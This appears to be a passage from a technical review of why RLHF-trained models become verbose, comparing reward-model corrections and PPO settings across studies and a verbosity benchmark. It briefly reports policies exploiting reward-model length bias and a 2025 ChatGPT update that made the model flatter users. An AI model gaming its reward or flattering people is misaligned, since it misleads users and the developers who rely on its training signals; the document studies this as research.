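Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by optimizing against it, with at least two starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and quality. They prove that knowing the changes in true quality and in every other unwanted feature is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and in practice nobody has a complete list of unwanted features. Still, none of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with this kind of evidence.

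### What a penalty reveals about the cause

If a length penalty shortens answers, that doesn't show what made them long, and the same is true of a higher β. A penalty of k per token removes ks²/β tokens whatever the cause. If quality also holds up, the extra length wasn't needed for quality, but this still doesn't show where it came from.

The size of the penalty needed to stop answers from growing would be better evidence. If the reward model is the only cause, growth should stop when the penalty per token equals the slope of reward against length, measured by comparing the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If answers kept growing under a larger penalty, the optimizer would have to be adding length. None of these studies measured the slope during training. On RLCD, answers grew by 13 tokens even though the penalty appears to have exceeded the slope, which would fit a small contribution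 from PPO. But the estimate of the slope is crude, and reward may rise more steeply for answers as short as 59 tokens.

The unpenalized runs by Lamparth and colleagues are more informative about the cause of verbosity than the penalized ones. With a reward model that has little length bias, answers grew by 6%, compared with 130% on WebGPT in 2023. This fits the explanation that reward-model bias makes answers longer, although the starting model had already been through its developer's post-training and may already have been wordy. The runs also used GRPO, so they don't show how PPO would have behaved with the same reward model.

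## Changing the reward model while keeping PPO fixed

If the reward model makes answers longer, PPO with the same settings and a less biased reward model should produce shorter ones. This is the most direct test of the reward explanation. The harmlessness run was one such test, but it changed the training goal as well as the bias. The experiments in this section keep helpfulness as the goal and change how the reward model learns it.

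### Three changes to the preference data

Singhal and colleagues retrained their reward models in three ways. One of these, length balancing, makes the longer answer win as often as the shorter one in the training data. The researchers grouped pairs into 10-token bins by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was than the rejected one. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs in which it was longer until the counts matched. Given how often the longer answer won in the original data, this must have removed at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack Exchange and 26% in RLCD.

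Data augmentation adds pairs in which a rejected answer to the given prompt is labeled as better than a preferred answer to a different prompt. These pairs made the training set 25% larger. The method doesn't target length, but it may counteract length bias slightly, because rejected answers tend to be shorter than preferred ones, so the added pairs tend to favor the shorter answer.

Confidence truncation is the retraining described earlier, on the roughly half of the pairs in which a previous reward model had low confidence.

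The table shows each reward model's accuracy, the correlation between its scores and response length within a prompt, and the results of running PPO with it. Win rates are against PPO with the standard reward model.

| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy | Correlation | Length after PPO | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT (SFT model: 100 tokens) | | | | |
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 tokens | – |
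| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result | no result |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 tokens | 49% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 tokens | 44% |
| Stack Exchange (SFT model: 203 tokens) | | | | |
| Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 tokens | – |
| Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 tokens | 57% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 tokens | 58% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 tokens | 44% |
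| RLCD (SFT model: 59 tokens) | | | | |
| Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 tokens | – |
| Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 tokens | 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 tokens | 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 tokens | 50% |

The clearest result came from balanced data on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between reward and length fell to about zero. PPO then made answers 55 tokens shorter than the SFT model's, whereas standard PPO made them 54 tokens longer. The simulated raters still preferred the shorter answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time, although these raters tend to favor longer answers.

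The earlier formula for the optimal length, μ + a·s²/β, predicts a drop of roughly this size. If the slope a changes in proportion to the correlation, it falls from 0.013 to about −0.002, and answers should become 54 tokens shorter. The match is this close partly by luck, because the value 0.013 holds only if length accounts for the whole reward gain. If length accounted for only about half, the predicted drop would be 25 tokens.

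The balanced reward model was also less accurate than the standard one, yet it trained a better policy. A reward model can become more accurate by using length to match the labels, but this teaches the policy nothing useful. Some of the balanced policy's 57% win rate may come from finishing its answers, since nearly all of standard PPO's answers hit the 256-token cap. But the policy trained with mismatched pairs also hit the cap, and its win rate was 58%.

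### Where the correlation and the length disagree

On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias is harder to remove on this dataset. Much of the correlation may also come from helpfulness rather than length itself. A reward model that learns to recognize helpful content from balanced pairs may still score the longer of eight sampled answers higher, because in answers of about 59 tokens, the longer ones often contain more help.

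The results for the mismatched pairs fit the reward explanation less well. The pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets, but answers became much shorter only on WebGPT. The cap could be hiding a difference on Stack Exchange, but it can't explain RLCD, where answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under the standard reward model.

But a correlation doesn't measure how much each extra token adds to the reward. Suppose the mismatched pairs also teach the Stack Exchange model to score relevance, which widens the spread of its scores by half. The correlation then falls from 0.55 to 0.37 even if the reward per extra token hasn't changed. On RLCD, the reward per extra token would have risen if the spread grew by more than 56%. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model was highly confident about the added pairs, so a wider spread is plausible, but they don't report the spread.

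The scale of the reward scores may also explain the opposite surprise on WebGPT. Training the reward model on low-confidence pairs left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.67, but removed more than two thirds of the extra length. If that model's scores were closer together, the same β would have constrained the policy more. The result, 141 tokens and a 44% win rate, was indeed similar to that of the run with β tripled, which ended with 120 tokens and a 45% win rate.

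Balancing failed on WebGPT in a different way. The reward model was 52.6% accurate, below the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer, so it had learned almost nothing once balancing removed length as a cue. The PPO result is missing, probably because the reward didn't rise in training.

### A reward model with a separate head for length

*ODIN* leaves the preference data alone and changes the reward model's training. Instead of one final layer that computes the score, its reward model has two, called heads, which read the same internal representation h. The quality head computes r_Q = W_Q · h and the length head computes r_L = W_L · h. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their sum:

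ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺)] − [r_Q(x, y⁻) + r_L(x, y⁻)])

Only the sum of the length head's and quality head's scores has to predict the preference, so the length head can account for the part that length explains. If the preferred answer's total score is higher by 1 and the length head contributes 0.4 of that difference, the quality head needs to contribute only 0.6.

Nothing in this loss makes the heads divide the work that way, so the researchers add a second term, where ℓ is the answer's length and the correlations run over a training batch:

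length loss = |corr(r_Q, ℓ)| − corr(r_L, ℓ)

If the quality head's correlation with length is 0.3 and the length head's is 0.6, the loss is −0.3. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's correlation is 1 and the quality head's is 0.

A third term keeps the two heads from relying on the same part of the representation:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

This term is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the researchers normalize the weights. They add the three losses with equal weight. They discard the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy receives only r_Q as its reward.

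They trained this model and an ordinary one on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by people. In 66% of the test pairs, people had preferred the longer answer.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
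| Two heads, length loss only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, both extra losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation between reward and length nearly disappears, and accuracy barely falls. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the corrected model still picks the longer one more than half the time. Part of the reason may be that a batch consists mostly of answers to different prompts. The model can therefore reduce the correlation by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that tend to get long ones, which leaves its rankings within each prompt unchanged. The last column shows that some rankings did change, but fewer than one would expect from a correlation near zero.

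### The trade-off between score and length

*ODIN* compared the reward models the same way it compared PPO settings, by the frontier of the best GPT-4 scores that policies reached at each average answer length. The policies started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and were tested on 300 prompts.

The two-headed model's frontier was higher than the ordinary one's at every length from 210 tokens up, under both PPO and ReMax. The ordinary reward model was tuned more extensively. Its PPO search covered up to 324 combinations of learning rate, clipping range, β, reward clipping and batch size, according to *ODIN*, though the researchers didn't finish all of them. Its frontier also included runs with a length penalty. A frontier keeps the best of many noisy scores, so a larger search raises it through luck alone, which makes the two-headed model's lead more convincing.

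Human evaluators agreed with GPT-4. Eight students compared policies trained with the two-headed reward model to policies of similar length trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred the two-headed model's policies in every comparison, most clearly at 260 tokens.

Those 260-token answers were still 40 tokens longer than Vicuna's. Even with the correlation removed, length continued to depend on the training settings. The remaining growth could come from useful content, from the length preference that survives within prompts, or from the optimizer, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

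### Later reward models and their policies

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that removing length entirely is a mistake, because some questions call for long answers. Their method, adaptive length-bias mitigation, keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

The comparison covers four reward models on WebGPT, all with the same PPO settings and normalized scores. Normalization removes much of the uncertainty about reward scale. The last column shows how each policy compares with the one trained on the ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4o.

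| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Length after PPO | Wins / ties / losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 198 tokens | 16 / 34 / 50% |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 tokens | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 tokens | 25 / 30 / 45% |
| Two heads, length head discarded | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 tokens | 28 / 41 / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 tokens | 37 / 35 / 28% |

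Changing only the reward model cut the average answer length from 261 tokens to 125. With the two-headed reward model, answers grew by 8 tokens instead of 63, and the policy's record against the ordinary policy was nearly even. If PPO made answers much longer by itself, it should have done so here too, so this is the best single piece of evidence that the reward model drives length under PPO.

The differences in quality are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 100 prompts, and with that few, 37 wins to 28 losses could easily be chance. The policy trained on balanced data clearly lost, so shorter isn't always better. Overcorrection also harms the reward model itself, since Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models prefer concise wrong answers to longer correct ones.

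Of the four reward models, the adaptive one has the correlation between reward and length closest to zero, yet training with it lengthened answers by 30 tokens. A reward model that favors length on only some prompts can have a correlation of zero across all prompts and still lengthen answers on those prompts. Bu and colleagues also report that in preliminary experiments, not every model and dataset showed answers growing to exploit the reward.

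*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses a small classifier to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to make this prediction difficult while still predicting preferences. After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for the adaptive method and 754 for the baseline, which is probably the policy trained with an uncorrected reward model. The reduction from the baseline is only 10%, but the correction was also small, lowering the correlation with length from 0.533 to 0.468.

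On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the corrected reward model won 31.3% of comparisons, against 29.4% for the one trained with Skywork's standard reward model. The gap widened when length was controlled, to 19.7% against 13.2%. The adaptive method scored only 10.6% there, so its good result on WebGPT didn't carry over.

Other researchers have tested corrected reward models without PPO. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. It then trains the reward model to fit preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions, and alternates between the two every eight steps. The predicted score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, much as the reward slope did across the WebGPT runs.

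They used each reward model for best-of-eight sampling and for DPO. Best-of-eight sampling picks the highest-scoring of eight answers from the SFT model. For DPO, the reward model relabeled 8,000 preference pairs, and the policy trained on the new labels. The table gives average length and length-controlled win rate against the SFT model.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best of eight | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma2-9B, best of eight | Gemma2-9B, DPO |
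| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 148 tokens, 68.3% | 254 tokens, 58.6% | 179 tokens, 62.9% | 267 tokens, 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 144 tokens, 69.2% | 227 tokens, 57.7% | 158 tokens, 62.7% | 250 tokens, 57.8% |
| Two heads | 115 tokens, 71.4% | 244 tokens, 58.9% | 168 tokens, 63.5% | 214 tokens, 58.0% |
| Bias fitting | 125 tokens, 72.6% | 174 tokens, 62.2% | 123 tokens, 66.7% | 189 tokens, 59.5% |

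Best-of-eight uses no optimizer, so only the reward model can explain why the chosen answers differ in length. With DPO, relabeling the same pairs shortened the trained policy's answers by about 30% on both models. These results show how much a reward model can lengthen or shorten answers, but they don't show the effect under PPO.

### Varying the strength of the correction

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, come closest to varying the bias by degrees. They froze the value model from an earlier PPO run on math problems and used its estimate of whether an answer was correct as the reward. This model tended to give shorter answers higher scores. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, its score correlated with length at −0.43.

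When PPO used the uncorrected score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning. Other runs subtracted a length correction from the score. Whether answers drifted shorter or longer depended on the strength of the correction, as expected if the reward determines length. The experiments used one update per batch and set PPO's λ to 1, which rules out two of the ways PPO's settings can affect length. However, there was no KL penalty to limit changes in length, so the drift may have been larger than in ordinary RLHF.

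They then replaced the corrected score with 1 if it exceeded a cutoff and 0 otherwise. This stopped the policy from exploiting length, and reward clipping can do so for the same reason.

The experiment used checkable math problems and a value model trained on correct answers, not human preferences. It supports the general point that PPO makes responses longer or shorter depending on which the reward favors.

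### Comparison with changes to the optimizer

Singhal and colleagues tested changes to the reward model and changes to the optimizer on the same datasets. The table gives the range of results for the runs that worked. It groups a higher β, reward scaling, length penalties and dropped answers as optimizer changes.

| Dataset | SFT model | Standard PPO | Reward-model changes | Optimizer changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
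| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 139–141 tokens, won 44–49% | 120–128 tokens, won 45–49% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 148–256 tokens, won 44–58% | 249–250 tokens, won 45–46% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 82–112 tokens, won 44–50% | 72–97 tokens, won 41–44% |

Optimizer changes shortened answers more than reward-model changes did on WebGPT and RLCD. Reward-model changes shortened them more on Stack Exchange, but that advantage comes almost entirely from the run with balanced data. Two of the eight reward-model runs beat standard PPO in quality, while none of the eight optimizer runs did.

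*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also reports higher accuracy from correcting the reward model than from penalizing length. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PPO with a penalty of 0.001 per token lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 61.4%, while PPO with the corrected reward model raised it to 66.2%. About three quarters of that rise came from TriviaQA. With a second starting model, the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and the corrected reward model raised it by 3.6.

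These comparisons are unfair in two ways. First, the size of an optimizer effect depends on how far the researcher changes the setting. A high enough β would stop almost all growth in length, but also almost all learning. Second, raising β can't make answers shorter than the SFT model's when the reward favors length, so it couldn't have matched the 148 tokens on Stack Exchange. Comparing quality at equal length, as *ODIN* does, avoids both problems.

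Singhal and colleagues used the same KL coefficient β in their experiments, but this didn't keep PPO strictly fixed. A retrained reward model may spread its scores differently, which would change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Some of the apparent effect of the reward model could therefore come from the KL penalty.

Four of the 12 optimizer runs failed, compared with one of the nine reward-model runs, and these missing results bias the comparison in favor of the reward model. Unstable training may explain the optimizer failures better than any limit on what the optimizer can do. The simulated raters also prefer longer answers, so a good correction that shortens answers may look worse than it is.

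The PPO experiments were also incomplete. *ODIN* kept λ at 0.95, and neither it nor Singhal and colleagues tested a different divisor for the loss or a penalty for answers without an EOS token. Their results show that correcting the reward model works better than raising β or penalizing length, but they don't show how much the other settings contribute.

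## What can be said about assistants whose training is unpublished

Singhal and colleagues could trace extra length to the reward model because they had trained it and could replace it. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial assistant, because companies rarely release the reward model or the training settings. Published recipes disclose more, but they still omit several settings that affect length.

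### What published recipes disclose

The table compares six recipes. Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's summarization model, which Huang and colleagues reproduced. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models. The last two recipes use the verl library. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) ran PPO with a learned reward model, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) used GRPO to train models that imitate users rather than assistants. "Not stated" means that the recipe's account of its reinforcement learning gives no value, though the code may have used one.

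| Recipe | β | Score normalization | Answer without EOS | Length cap | Loss averaging | Length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 0.05 | Human summaries average 0 | Not stated | 48 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | Demonstrations average 0 | Not stated | About 1,000 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 0.01 (7B, 13B), 0.005 (34B, 70B) | Whitened scores | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
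| Summarization reproduction, 2024 | 0.05 | Human summaries average 0, whitening optional | Scores −1 | 53 tokens | Not stated, but code is public | Not stated |
| Steering study, 2026 | 0.001 | Not stated | Not stated | 256 tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| User simulators, 2026 | 0.001 | Not stated beyond GRPO | Not stated | 1,024 tokens | Mean over tokens | Applies outside a range around the human answer's length |

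All six give β, but only one gives the score for an answer without an EOS token, and only one states how it averages the loss. Library defaults are not a reliable substitute for the missing details. The steering study, for example, used a modified version of verl's PPO trainer.

The β values are also hard to compare. Meta whitened the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, partly to balance the two, so its β of 0.01 probably applies to scores with a standard deviation of about 1. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores but didn't rescale them. Relative to the scores, InstructGPT's β of 0.02 was as strong as Meta's if the standard deviation of its scores was 2, and four times as strong if it was 0.5.

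The steering study used the same Skywork reward model as Lamparth and colleagues, but set β to 0.001 instead of 0.02. All else being equal, the same reward slope would add 20 times as much length at this lower β, up to the cap.

Meta reported combining two reward models for Llama 2. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for answers with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Singhal's experiments, harmlessness preferences favored short answers and helpfulness preferences favored long ones, so the relationship between length and reward in Llama 2 may have depended on which model supplied the score. OpenAI reported mixing ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's PPO updates, which could also have affected when the model ended its answers.

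Tülu 3, a family of open models, isn't in the table because it used PPO mainly on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training with DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a final β of 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for the 70-billion one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which built on the earlier Tülu 2 models, used PPO with learned reward models. It set β to 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, and gave truncated answers a score of about −10.

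Training on checkable answers sometimes omits the KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 because earlier work had found that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. Without the penalty, even a slight reward for length could push answers toward the length cap, which was 3,072 tokens in that study.

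### How one missing score blocks an explanation

OpenAI released a paper, code and a trained checkpoint for its summarization work, but Huang and colleagues still had to infer from the code and the checkpoint's summaries what score a summary without an EOS token received in training. They only "suspect" it was −1.

The summaries would look much the same under other explanations. The SFT model was trained on short human summaries, each presumably followed by EOS, so it may already have learned when to stop. Or the code may have used the reward model's own score for unfinished text, and that score could have been low enough to discourage such text.

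Stiennon and colleagues report that their policies learned to write longer summaries, but the explanation depends on whether training included an EOS penalty. If it did, the reward model may have strongly favored length while the penalty kept summaries under the cap. If it didn't, the modest growth suggests that the reward model only mildly preferred length. The summaries alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

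Even less is public about newer commercial systems. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI, remarked that the company's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special token. We can't tell from this remark how those systems score an unfinished answer.

### What developers have said about verbosity

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote that the model was "often excessively verbose" (OpenAI, 2022). It attributed this to bias in the training data, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which means raising a reward model's score so far that the answers stop improving or get worse.

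The first cause fits the reward explanation. The second requires both a flaw in the reward model and an optimizer that pushes far enough to exploit it. OpenAI's account is therefore consistent with the weak version of the optimizer explanation but doesn't support the strong one. The account deserves some weight because OpenAI had access to the training records, but OpenAI gave no measurements and didn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

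The first cause, trainers' preference for longer answers, is a little surprising. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers that a helpful answer isn't overly long or rambling and doesn't repeat the question, and it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT's trainers may never have received this guidance, because OpenAI changed the instructions over the course of the InstructGPT project.

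NVIDIA's 2025 report on Nemotron 3 Nano is a more recent and more specific first-hand account than OpenAI's. According to the report, most of the growth in output was in the reasoning trace, and the developers added a length penalty.

OpenAI was more specific about a different fault, the flattery that followed a ChatGPT update in 2025. According to the summary in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new model, although expert testers felt something was off. Outsiders who noticed the flattery did not know which reward OpenAI had added. An equally detailed account of verbosity would be much more useful than the two causes given in the 2022 post.

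### Measured verbosity

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures how much assistants write when a very short answer is enough. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts, of which 60 are unclear inputs such as "42" or a row of punctuation, 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. Each prompt has a reference answer, the shortest one the researchers judged correct, clear and sufficient.

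A model's score on a prompt is how many characters longer its reply is than the reference answer, with a minimum of zero. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the reference is "0", and a reply that also gives the Fahrenheit value and a note about impurities scores 146. The count excludes Markdown symbols and any reasoning the provider reports separately from the answer. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores for the three categories.

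The leaderboard has 76 entries for 62 models, because 14 models appear both with and without reasoning. The table shows median excess characters for some of the models. For any that appear twice, it gives the figure without reasoning.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | YapIndex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
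| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest YapIndex and GLM-4.5 the highest, and the median across models was about 274. The results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

The least verbose model belongs to the same GPT-3.5 series as the ChatGPT that OpenAI called excessively verbose. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI may have made later versions more concise, and a model that is brief on one-word questions can still be verbose on open-ended ones.

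Borisov and colleagues also report a slight upward trend in verbosity by release date across 57 models, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. Verbosity can also change quickly between one developer's releases. GLM 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had YapIndex values of 1,427, 931 and 66. The uncertainty is large for the first two, but far too small to explain the drop to 66. The benchmark doesn't show whether the developer changed the reward model, the optimizer, the demonstrations or something else.

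Borisov and colleagues note that excess text on factual questions is consistent with preference training that rewards length, but it is also consistent with other explanations. Their benchmark, YapBench, compares each answer with the shortest sufficient one rather than with the SFT model's answer, so it measures how verbose an assistant is but can't show how much of that came from RLHF.

### Why different training runs can give the same length

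The earlier formula for average length, μ + a·s²/β, shows why the finished answers can't reveal the cause. In the invented examples below, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the SFT model's answer lengths, and a is the reward per extra token.

| Training run | μ | s | a | β | Average length after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong bias, strong KL penalty | 100 | 30 | 0.0080 | 0.060 | 220 tokens |
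| Weak bias, weak KL penalty | 100 | 30 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 220 tokens |
| Mild bias, variable SFT lengths | 100 | 60 | 0.0010 | 0.030 | 220 tokens |
| No bias, long demonstrations | 220 | 30 | 0 | Any | 220 tokens |

In the first run, the reward model gives an answer with 100 extra tokens a 69% chance of being preferred, other things equal. In the second, the chance is only 51%, but the KL penalty is too weak to limit even this very small bias. Raising β to 0.06 in the second run would cut the growth from 120 tokens to 6. The first run already uses that β, so fixing it would take a better reward model. A user who sees only the 220-token answers can't tell which change would help.

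Collecting more answers wouldn't solve the problem, because multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

If a developer released the SFT model, outsiders could compare it with the final policy and use DPO's formula to estimate r/β for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. If training had come close to the optimum, this would give them the ratio of the slope to β. They would still need either the reward model or β to separate the two.

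The developer of a commercial assistant may not have used PPO at all, and Park and colleagues found that DPO can double answer length without it. Settings applied after training also affect length. On YapBench, turning on reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.2's index from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. Borisov and colleagues ran these tests without a system prompt, whereas a chat product may have one that asks for brief or detailed answers.

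### Records that would separate the causes

Developers could settle much of this from records they probably already have or could easily collect.

| Record | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Lengths of the SFT model's answers to the same prompts | How much length RLHF added |
| Scores and lengths of several policy answers per prompt, throughout training | The reward slope and any change in it |
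| β, any changes to it, reward scaling and KL divergence | How strongly the penalty opposed the slope |
| Share of answers cut off at the cap, and their scores | Whether training encouraged the policy to stop |
| Algorithm, λ, loss divisor and average advantage at each length | Whether the updates favored length more than the reward did |
| Length penalties, filters and system prompts | Any direct attempts to control length |

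The KL divergence is useful even without the reward model, because it limits how much RLHF can have changed the distribution of response lengths. *Tulu 3* reports a divergence well below 1 in one run, probably because the learning rate was low. If the SFT model's response lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 tokens, a divergence of 1 could raise the average by at most about 42 tokens. A model with a constant chance of stopping at each token could lengthen its responses much more for the same divergence, so outsiders would also need the SFT model's length distribution to calculate the limit.

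Even with complete records from one training run, researchers could only estimate how much each cause contributed to verbosity. A more direct test would need extra runs that change only the reward or one optimizer setting, each repeated with several random seeds.

Failed runs belong in these records too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) argues that published work covers only the small fraction of runs that succeeded. Verma instead links reported results to manifests, files that record each run's details for readers to compare. Records of a failed run with a higher β or a stricter EOS penalty could show whether the developer had a workable way to shorten answers without changing the reward model.
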